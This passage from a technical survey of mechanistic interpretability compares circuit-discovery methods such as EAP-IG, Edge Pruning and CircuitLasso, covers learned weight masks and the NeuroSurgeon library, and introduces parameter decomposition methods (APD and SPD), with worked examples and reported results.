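EAP-IG has an advantage over EAP because it finds more of the 50 or so most important edges, and most of the remaining 32,000 hardly matter. Across all edges, its scores correlate more strongly with real patching effects than EAP's do, but its errors are barely smaller, and its ranking agrees less well with the ranking from patching.

These experiments also cast doubt on earlier researchers' practice of judging the methods by their overlap with hand-traced circuits. A circuit can include nearly all the right nodes and still fail because it lacks one essential edge. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For the year-comparison task, the corresponding figure was 51%.

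Overlap can also mislead when used to compare tasks. Hanna and colleagues built one circuit for naming a country from its capital and another for naming a word's category. The overlap between the two circuits' nodes was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't show this difference, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

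Jafari and colleagues (2025) try to improve the estimate itself with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in the attribution score with a relevance value. The method computes this value by passing the output's score back through the layers according to fixed rules. On 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, RelP came closer to real patching effects than ordinary attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks. However, Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that a closer match across all parts of a model need not produce a more faithful circuit.

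### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges an edge by what happens when it goes, given the deletions so far, and EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately. Neither approach looks for the best set of edges as a whole. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem over all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from node $j$ to node $i$ a gate $g_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Node $i$ then computes

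$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j g_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - g_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is the current output of node $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the corrupt prompt. With a gate of 1 the edge works normally, with a gate of 0 it carries the corrupt value, and in between it carries a mixture. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the gates gradually:

1. Give every edge a gate, and give every node another that can shut off all its outgoing edges at once.
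2. Run a batch of clean prompts through the gated model and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
3. Add a penalty that pushes the share of closed gates towards a target, and raise the target as training proceeds.
4. Update the gates by gradient descent and repeat.
5. Round each gate to 0 or 1 at the end. The edges with open gates are the circuit.

The gates follow a "hard concrete" distribution, a standard way to learn choices that must end up as yes or no. Bhaskar and colleagues first tried the search without node gates and had trouble getting it to close enough edges.

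On a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was small for tasks with one template or a choice between two pronouns. Edge Pruning was also tested on two models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers knew the true circuits in advance. It recovered both circuits exactly, as ACDC had done with zero ablation.

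Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3.87 million edges, using the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. The shared edges alone scored 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with examples, so the model probably uses many of the same edges for both kinds of prompt.

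The accuracies overstate how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit agreed with the model only 90% of the time. If every answer is either true or false, the circuit must have been wrong on about 6.4% of the expressions where the model was right, and right on about 3.6% where the model was wrong. It therefore corrects about a fifth of the model's mistakes, a smaller version of the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in the hand-traced indirect-object circuit. A thousand edges are also a lot to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region, leaving the rest for later work.

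An optimiser that can adjust thousands of gates may also assemble a subnetwork that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running several search methods on a network with scrambled weights, where there should have been no circuit to find. An earlier technique that learns a mask over whole components still fit the scrambled network to some extent, more so with zero ablation than with corrupt values. ACDC was less prone to this. Bhaskar and colleagues test their circuits on prompts that were not used in the search, which guards against fitting the particular prompts but not against assembling a subnetwork that the model doesn't use.

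### What the searches cost

The table lists the passes each method needs over its prompts and the results Bhaskar and colleagues obtained on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each timed circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges, and each run used a single H100 graphics processor. Lower KL divergence is better.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | With 200 prompts | With 100,000 prompts |
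|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | about one per edge | none | KL 0.92, 5.2 hours | too slow to run |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | KL 3.47, 21 seconds | KL 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 5, plus those that store the outputs | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Edge Pruning | at least one per training step | one per training step | KL 0.25, 46 minutes | KL 0.20, 51 minutes |

The running time of ACDC and EAP grows with the number of prompts. Edge Pruning ran for a fixed number of training steps and processed about 96,000 prompts in total, whether it drew them from a large set or reused the same 200. It therefore takes over a hundred times as long as EAP on a small set, but about a quarter as long as EAP on a very large one.

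Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits in this comparison did worse than guessing. However, the test favours Edge Pruning, which minimises this divergence during training. EAP-IG would have been a more interesting comparison than EAP, because it can use the divergence and EAP cannot.

Edge Pruning also needs more memory. Each node receives its own mixture of clean and corrupt values, so the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. The CodeLlama experiment used 32 H100s. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest first using a fast method such as EAP to reduce the number of candidate edges.

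### Regression in place of intervention

All these searches depend on corrupt prompts. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method that only watches the model run. They want circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, where each layer can have many thousands of units and testing or scoring every pair becomes very expensive. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations in one forward pass over ordinary inputs, then looks for a small set of earlier units that predicts each later one:

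$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \;\|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|A\|_1$$

$X$ holds the recorded activations, with one row per unit and one column per input. A nonzero entry $A_{ij}$ is an edge from unit $i$ to unit $j$. The first term measures the prediction error, and the second sets most entries to exactly zero. The program also fixes at zero any entry for an edge from a later part of the model to an earlier one. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution, as it can when learning gates.

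Yin and colleagues claim to match the accuracy of EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. They tested accuracy on 16 synthetic cases and the indirect-object task from InterpBench, a collection of models with known circuits, by counting the differences between each recovered graph and the true one. Across all their experiments, they used models of up to nine billion parameters. Their estimate of the computation assumes that EAP-IG needs one backward pass per input, but Hanna and colleagues use five, so the reduction may be larger than Yin and colleagues calculate. Their regression isn't guaranteed to need less computation in every setting, because its computation grows with the square of the number of places it covers in the model, while that of EAP-IG grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompts. The regression has the clearest advantage with long prompts and few places.

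An edge in this graph is only a statistical dependence. Two units may rise and fall together because a third, outside the regression, influences both. Yin and colleagues describe their model as a surrogate that aims to recover which units influence which, not the size of each causal effect. They optimise the graph's structure rather than its faithfulness, and they leave an experimental comparison with learned masks to future work. A graph found this way is a candidate circuit that researchers still have to confirm with interventions.

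### How the ablation changes the ranking

Which of these methods works best can depend on how one removes an edge. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC and two older methods recovered the hand-traced circuits, once using corrupt values and once using zeros. One of the older methods ranks components by their gradients, and the other is the mask over components from the scrambled-network test. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing would score about 0.5.

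| Method | Indirect object, corrupt values | Indirect object, zeros | Year comparison, corrupt values | Year comparison, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ranking | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Learned component mask | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

On the indirect-object task, ACDC leads with corrupt values but falls well behind the gradient ranking with zeros. In a Tracr model that reverses lists, ACDC scored a perfect 1.00 with zeros but only 0.20 with corrupt values. It makes sense that the choice affects the results, because corrupt values preserve whatever the two prompts have in common and zeros do not.

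Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation. They argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so the optimal circuit depends on the ablation.

Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between retained heads working, including those outside the circuit. Ablating edges is a stricter test because it can remove those connections too. The direction of patching also affects how strict the test is. If the experimenter feeds the model a corrupt prompt and restores clean values in the circuit's heads, clean information can leave those heads along edges outside the circuit. Feeding the model the clean prompt and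 corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that implements many kinds of ablation and several search algorithms, so researchers can repeat a test under different conditions. They report that it is much faster than the earlier implementations they tried. Libraries can implement the same named method differently. Hanna and colleagues inspected AutoCircuit's code and found that its variant of EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupt outputs of all nodes at once, rather than the input embeddings. Their own version gave more faithful circuits on five of the six tasks, while AutoCircuit's did better on the indirect object task.

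### A common benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare when each uses its own prompts, ablation and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which standardizes these choices. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable, each with a public leaderboard. Researchers can develop a method on a public test set, but its ranking comes from a private one, which makes it harder to tune the method to the test prompts.

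Entrants in the circuit track submit either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for each component, which the benchmark can use to build those circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve, so entrants can't report only the size at which their method does well. If one method reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 with 1% of the edges and another needs 20%, they would look equally good when tested only at 20%, but the area under the curve distinguishes them. The score does not measure completeness.

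BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), two strategies worked particularly well in the circuit track. Some entries combined several methods into an ensemble, and some filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Each strategy reduces noise in the scores, which suggests that part of the error in a single run of a single method is random and that researchers can remove some of it without a new search algorithm.

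## Learned masks over weights and neurons, and the NeuroSurgeon library

Edge Pruning puts its gates on the connections between components. An older family of methods puts them on single weights or neurons, and most of these methods need no corrupt prompts. The researcher freezes the trained weights $w$, gives each weight a gate $m_i$, and trains only the gates:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n}\; L_{\text{task}}(m \odot w) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

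Here $m \odot w$ means that each gate multiplies its own weight. The first term is the loss on examples of one task. The second counts the open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. To mask a neuron, the researcher assigns one gate to all the weights connected to it.

The task loss usually compares the subnetwork's output with the right answers, not with the full model's output. The search therefore selects weights that can do the task, whether or not the full model uses them for it, and most doubts about learned masks come from this.

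A set of $n$ gates has $2^n$ possible masks, usually too many to test one by one, and gradient descent cannot adjust a gate that is either on or off. The methods differ mainly in how they solve these two problems.

### Hard-concrete gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed a random gate for pruning networks during training. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log \alpha$, which controls how likely it is to be open. At every training step the program sets the gate as follows:

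1. Sample a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log \alpha)/\beta\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a low temperature $\beta$ pushes it towards one end or the other.
3. Stretch it to a slightly wider range, from $\gamma < 0$ to $\zeta > 1$, with $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$.
4. Clip it back with $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$. This $z$ is the gate.

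Without the last two steps a gate could approach 0 but never reach it. Stretching moves some of the values below 0 or above 1, and clipping turns these into exact zeros and ones. The values in between still have a slope that gradient descent can follow. The probability that the gate is open, meaning anything other than exactly 0, is

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

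Louizos and colleagues used $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$ in all their experiments. For a gate with $\log \alpha = 0$, the formula gives a probability of $\sigma(\tfrac{2}{3}\log 11) = \sigma(1.60)$, or about 0.83. If $u = 0.1$, then $s$ is 0.036 and $\bar{s}$ is −0.057, so the gate closes. If $u = 0.3$, the gate's value is 0.16. The table shows how the probabilities change with $\log \alpha$.

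| $\log \alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The sum of the open probabilities is the expected number of open gates. It varies smoothly with every $\log \alpha$, so it can replace the count in the penalty.

After training, the researcher needs one fixed mask. To get it, Louizos and colleagues replace $s$ with $\sigma(\log \alpha)$, then stretch and clip it as before, which leaves a gate with $\log \alpha = 0$ at 0.5. Gates between 0 and 1 are fine for pruning, but they scale weights instead of keeping or deleting them. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which uses these gates to study a trained model, therefore rounds each one to 0 or 1.

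### Annealed gates, rounded gates and a baseline

Continuous sparsification trains the mask without random gates. Each gate is $\sigma(\beta s_i)$, where $s_i$ is the trainable number and $\beta$ rises during training. As $\beta$ rises from 1 to 200, a gate with $s_i = 0.05$ goes from 0.51 to 0.99995, while one with $s_i = -0.05$ goes from 0.49 to nearly 0. The soft mask therefore hardens during training, and at the end every gate with a positive $s_i$ is open. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) raised $\beta$ to 200 over 90 passes through the data. They chose this method because it had produced smaller and more accurate subnetworks than random gates in earlier pruning experiments.

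Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, round the gates to 0 or 1 at every training step, then compute gradients as if they had not rounded them. They point out that fractional gates could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes.

Magnitude pruning needs no training. It deletes a chosen share of the weights, starting with those closest to zero. Because it uses no task data, it returns the same subnetwork for addition as for multiplication. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) recommends it as a baseline for the learned masks.

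### A network that learned addition twice

Csordás and colleagues used masks to test whether networks keep different functions in different weights, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function recurs. They trained a small feedforward network and an LSTM (a network that processes its input in steps) to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. They then trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and the two masks shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. With the addition mask applied, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

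In another experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. It could have used one adder for both. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the first sum and then deleted every weight the mask had kept. The LSTM's accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on the second sum stayed at 100%. The feedforward network's accuracy after the deletion was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. Both networks had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is hard to learn because the weights that carry a number to it also transform the number.

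They also tried masks on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that the model must translate into sequences of moves. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all types of command, then trained masks on only some types. The masked networks failed on many of the omitted commands, although the same rules applied and the full networks could handle them. In the LSTM, when "jump" appeared only by itself in the mask's training data, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks use separate weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. The evidence for this is weaker than for the two adders, because the penalty closes any gate that the mask's training examples don't need, including gates on weights that a general rule would use for other commands.

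### Splitting a task into subtasks

*Break It Down* tested whether a network trained only on a combined rule keeps the parts of the rule separate. The researchers trained BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, to pick the odd one out from sets of four sentences. In one version, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the fourth broke the pattern, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people". The model could solve this by checking the subject and the verb separately, or by learning only to recognise the combination.

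The researchers trained a mask on a simpler task in which only the subject's number (singular or plural) mattered. They then tested the resulting subnetwork on sets where the odd sentence had either the wrong subject or the wrong verb. If the model handles the two checks separately, the subnetwork should do better on the subject sets, and the model with the subnetwork removed should do better on the verb sets. They repeated the procedure on two image models, using pairs of rules about whether shapes touch, whether one is inside another, and how many there are.

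In all 16 combinations of model, task and subtask, the subnetwork did significantly better on the subtask it had learned, but removing it left a significant difference between subtasks in only 8. Subnetworks that do a subtask are evidently much easier to find than ones whose removal harms that subtask in particular. In one image task, for instance, ResNet50 seemed to have a compact subnetwork for detecting contact between shapes, while its ability to count the shapes seemed to be spread more widely.

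Lepori and colleagues also chose each mask's settings partly by how selectively removing the subnetwork it picked out hurt performance on validation data. This is a reasonable way to look for modules, but it biases the results toward finding them. Each mask took about one GPU-hour to train, and the search over settings took about 2,448 GPU-hours. Language models that started from pretrained weights split into modules more reliably than those trained from scratch, but image models showed no such benefit.

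### Combining subnetworks

Masks are sets, so researchers can take the union of two and test what the result does. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing or swapping the first and last symbols. They applied continuous sparsification to neuron activations rather than weights, and replaced each masked activation with its mean. They also trained the masks to match the full model's output, which makes it less likely that a subnetwork does the task differently from the full model.

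The subnetwork for copying was the smallest and seemed to lie largely inside the others. The subnetworks for repeating, swapping, and "echo" (which outputs the string with its last symbol doubled) could all copy well, but the copying subnetwork did poorly on the other tasks. On the swap task, its faithfulness was 0.64 overall but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different symbols, because it kept copying. The subnetworks for reversing, swapping, and shifting shared more activations with one another than most pairs of subnetworks did, yet they did relatively poorly on one another's tasks, so overlap was again a poor predictor of function.

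Some unions could perform operations that neither subnetwork could perform alone. The subnetworks for repeating and reversing both failed at echo, but their union got 78% of the strings right. The union of swapping and reversing reached 33% on shifting, but only 45% on reversing, compared with 96% for the reversing subnetwork alone. Mondorf and colleagues take the gains as a sign of some modularity. Part of the gains may simply come from keeping more of the full model, which can already do all ten operations. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to a subnetwork would be a useful comparison.

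### Removing chosen facts

A mask can also select the weights to delete. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for small sets of weights whose removal makes GPT-2 unable to express certain facts, such as "A house is a building", but leaves the rest of its abilities alone. They took between 11 and 40 related facts at a time and trained a mask over the upper half of the layers with four losses:

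$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first three terms apply to the model left after the removal. The first pushes its predictions for the missing word towards equal probabilities for every token. The second and third penalise departures from the original model's predictions, on other facts and on ordinary text respectively. The last keeps the number of deleted weights small.

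The table gives average results for seven groups of facts in GPT-2 small. Perplexity rises as the model gives less probability to the right words. The learned and random weight masks each deleted 1.4% of the eligible weights. The neuron mask deleted 4.7%.

| Tested on | Original perplexity | Learned weight mask | Random weights | Learned neuron mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen facts | 162.4 | +590.9 | +24.3 | +715.9 |
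| Other facts | 73.2 | −0.2 | +14.6 | +22.2 |
| Ordinary text | 37.7 | +0.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |

The correct word for a chosen fact had ranked about 45th among the model's predictions, and it fell 321 places. Deleting single weights preserved other facts almost perfectly, but deleting whole neurons damaged them, as expected if neurons take part in several functions. The chosen facts also stayed suppressed when phrased in 20 other ways. In three larger GPT-2 models, average perplexity on the chosen facts rose by between 256 and 5,780, with negligible change elsewhere.

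The loss on other facts was essential because without it, the search suppressed all sentences of the same form. Perplexity rose by about 21,000 on the chosen facts and about 1,700 on the others. It barely changed on ordinary text, so a test on ordinary text alone would have missed the damage to the other facts.

Bayazit and colleagues then checked whether the facts were still missing after further training. They chose facts relevant to 363 questions from a multiple-choice test of common sense, deleted the corresponding weights, and trained the model on the test's training questions. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was about 23%, which was 14.4 points lower than the intact model's. Guessing would give 20%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, or used LoRA (which trains small added matrices), accuracy was at most 4 points lower than the intact model's.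 Either some of the knowledge had survived elsewhere or the model could relearn it.

These experiments do not show where the model stores the facts. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with a different random seed, the two masks typically shared only 3–4% of their combined weights. Deleting the union of three such masks raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 1,984, compared with an average of 379 for one mask. Deleting only the weights common to all three raised it by 8. If the facts depended on one small set of weights, the three searches should have found much the same set.

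### Can a mask create what it finds?

A weight mask has one switch for each weight it covers, and training those switches is a form of learning. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) cites work from 2018 that adapted an image classifier to new tasks by learning a mask over its weights, and later work that did the same with language models. A subnetwork that performs a task may therefore not have been a working part of the original model.

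Cao and colleagues tried to solve a related problem in probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to see whether they contain information such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the information may be in the model, or the probe may have learned to do the task itself. Their alternative, subnetwork probing, trains a hard-concrete mask over the model together with a simple output layer. As a control, they trained the same kind of mask on BERT after resetting its encoder (all the layers above the word embeddings) to random values, and again after also resetting the embeddings. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary probe with one hidden layer. Scores are percentages on each task's usual measure.

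| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Ordinary probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Ordinary probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For sentence structure, the mask scored 33 points higher on the trained model than on the one with a random encoder, so most of its success depended on what BERT had learned. For parts of speech, the difference was only 6 points. The embeddings alone contain a good deal of information about a word's usual part of speech, and a mask over random layers and an output layer could account for the rest of the random-encoder model's score. A researcher who saw only the score of 93.4 might have greatly overestimated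 how much the trained layers contribute.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a subnetwork probe is less able than an ordinary probe to learn a task on its own. This is clearly true for names in the fully random model. But for parts of speech, the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on both random models, and the two were level for sentence structure with a random encoder.

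Two further results count in favour of the masks. In the trained model, the surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers, with those for parts of speech lowest, then sentence structure, then names, while in the model with the random encoder they were spread evenly. Cao and colleagues also tried a single gate for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, instead of one for each of over 42 million weights. Accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure remained high, even though a mask with so few gates has much less freedom to assemble something new.

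The same control weakens some of the results from *Break It Down*. For three of the six subtasks in ResNet50, the pattern of results did not differ significantly from that of a randomly initialised model. It did differ for the other three and for all the subtasks in BERT-Small. Given these results and the masks that Conmy and colleagues fitted to a scrambled network, a learned mask should at least pass the random-network test.

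Another kind of control uses a model whose circuit is already known. Mondorf and colleagues compiled four of their string operations into transformers with Tracr, and their method recovered every neuron in the circuits. The method can find the right subnetwork when there is one, though compiled models are much tidier than trained ones.

The random deletions in the fact-removal experiment do not test this objection, because they were not optimised to do harm. A trained mask might suppress a fact by upsetting the balance among other weights, without deleting the weights that encode it. A more informative test would restrict the search to a random half of the weights and check whether it could still suppress the facts. The small overlap between masks trained with different seeds suggests that it might.

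### The NeuroSurgeon library

NeuroSurgeon is a Python library for training and testing these masks on models from Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used collection of pretrained models. Its central class, CircuitModel, is a wrapper around an existing model. According to the NeuroSurgeon documentation, a user works with it roughly as follows:

1. Choose the layers to mask, whether to mask weights or neurons, and one of three methods: hard-concrete gates, continuous sparsification (the default) or magnitude pruning.
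2. Wrap the model. CircuitModel replaces the chosen layers with mask layers and, by default, freezes the original weights.
3. Train on examples of the task. The wrapper adds the penalty on open gates to the loss, with a default $\lambda$ of $10^{-8}$ that the user should adjust to the size of the model.
4. Switch the ablation mode and run the tests again.

One ablation mode removes the subnetwork, and another replaces it with random weights. Two more provide comparisons by drawing a random mask of the same size, either from the whole layer or only from outside the subnetwork. To run the random-network control, users have to wrap a randomly initialised model and train a separate mask on it. None of the modes inserts activations from a corrupt prompt, so the results are not directly comparable with those of ACDC or Edge Pruning.

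The library also includes subnetwork probing as Cao and colleagues describe it. CircuitProbe trains a mask with a contrastive loss, which pulls together activations for inputs with the same label and pushes apart those for inputs with different labels. The probing tools support GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, BERT, RoBERTa, ViT and four smaller families. The list includes no recent open-weight language models, although CircuitModel itself can wrap a custom model if the library supports its layer types.

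A visualiser shows how one or two subnetworks are distributed over a model's layers. Lepori and colleagues demonstrate it on a two-layer transformer trained on addition and multiplication, much as Csordás and colleagues had done with other networks. They learned one mask for each operation, and each mask left out most of the model. The two subnetworks were almost identical in the first layer's MLP block but barely overlapped in the second layer's MLP block and two of its attention heads. This would fit a model that first processes the numbers in the same way for both operations and then handles each operation separately. However, the demonstration shows only where the subnetworks are, and a user would still have to remove each one to find out whether the model can still perform the other operation.

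NeuroSurgeon is free to install but does not appear to be under active development. The Python Package Index lists it at version 0.1.0, and the introduction to its documentation describes a research library tested with Python 3.9, which Python's developers stopped supporting in October 2025. Anyone starting a project with it should first check that it runs with the current version of Transformers.

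## Splitting the weight matrices into functional components

A mask keeps a weight or removes it, so it can't separate two functions that share that weight. Parameter decomposition instead writes a model's weights as a sum of parts, each of which can contribute to any weight, and looks for a sum in which only a few parts matter on any one input.

Take a matrix that is the sum of two mechanisms:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\4&-2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{P_A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}}_{P_B}$$

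Both parts are rank-one matrices, so each has the form $uv^\top$. Such a matrix measures how far the input points along the direction $v$ and writes that amount along the direction $u$. Suppose the model receives only the inputs $A = (1, 1)$ and $B = (1, -1)$.

| Part | Output on $A$ | Output on $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $P_A$ | (6, 2) | (0, 0) |
| $P_B$ | (0, 0) | (2, 6) |
| First column of $W$ | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
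| Second column of $W$ | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| All of $W$ | (6, 2) | (2, 6) |

The model needs only $P_A$ on input $A$ and only $P_B$ on input $B$. No mask could find these parts, because the model needs all four weights to get either output right. Splitting $W$ into its two columns also gives parts that add up to $W$, but the model needs both columns on both inputs. Because many sets of parts add up to the same matrix, the method has to prefer those that use few parts on each input.

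### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and splits it into vectors of the same length, called parameter components. (These are unrelated to the heads and MLP blocks usually called components.) Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues argue that a single parameter component could still represent this fact, and that removing that component should change nothing on inputs where the model doesn't use the fact.

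They start from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but needlessly long. APD looks for a shorter one with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parameter components. This is a stricter requirement than the faithfulness of a circuit, since models with different weights can behave alike.
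- The minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each parameter component matters on an input. It keeps the $k$ highest-scoring ones and trains their sum to give the original output.
- The simplicity loss pushes each parameter component towards low rank and few layers. Without some such limit, the whole model could count as one component.

APD recovered the expected mechanisms in three toy models with a small error, but it would be hard to use on a real model. Each parameter component takes as much memory as the model. The results also depend heavily on $k$, which researchers would rarely know in advance, and on gradient estimates, which can be poor.

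### Ablating each piece by a random amount

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method known as SPD. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes 1,536 numbers to store. The matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several matrices, researchers have to group its pieces afterwards.

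SPD also replaces the fixed $k$ with a learned estimate, $g_c(x)$, of how important piece $c$ is on input $x$. A value of 0 means that one can ablate the piece by any amount without changing the output, and 1 means that it must stay intact. A very small network for each piece predicts this value from $v_c^\top a$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix. Each training step works as follows:

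1. Run the original model on an input and predict $g_c$ for every piece.
2. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and multiply the piece by $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$.
3. Rebuild the weight matrices from the scaled pieces, run the model again and compare the outputs.
4. Adjust the pieces and the importance networks to reduce four losses.

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose |
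|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the pieces | Makes the pieces add up to the original model |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output when every matrix has scaled pieces | Makes the important pieces sufficient, however much of the others remains |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same, with one matrix scaled at a time | Gives a less noisy training signal |
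| Importance minimality | $\sum_c \lvert g_c(x)\rvert^p$ | Keeps the importance values low, since a value of 1 for every piece would otherwise be a perfect solution |

On input $A$ in the example, $P_A$ has an importance of 1 and $P_B$ has an importance of 0. The output is (6, 2) whatever random number scales $P_B$. The importance values add up to 1, but they would add up to 2 if the pieces were the columns.

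A third input shows why each piece gets its own random number. On $C = (1, 0)$ the output is (4, 4), and the model needs both $P_A$ and $P_B$. A decomposition could cheat by adding a special piece for this input,

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

together with $-Q$, so that the sum is still $W$. If the test simply deleted all the unimportant pieces, the cheat would pass, because $P_A$ alone handles $A$, $P_B$ alone handles $B$ and $Q$ alone handles $C$. Independent scaling exposes it. On input $A$, keeping 75% of $Q$ and 25% of $-Q$ changes the output from (6, 2) to (8, 4).

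Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the extreme case in which every training example has its own piece. Such a decomposition would reproduce every output on the training data, but it would amount to a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

### Toy models

The first test of SPD used the toy model of superposition, in which five features share two dimensions. The model uses a column of its weight matrix only when the matching feature is active, so the correct decomposition has one piece per column. SPD used five of its 20 available pieces and left the rest close to zero. On average, the five were 99% as long as the columns they matched, compared with about 90% for APD. The next test inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the model. SPD correctly represented this matrix with two more pieces, but APD failed on the modified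 model.

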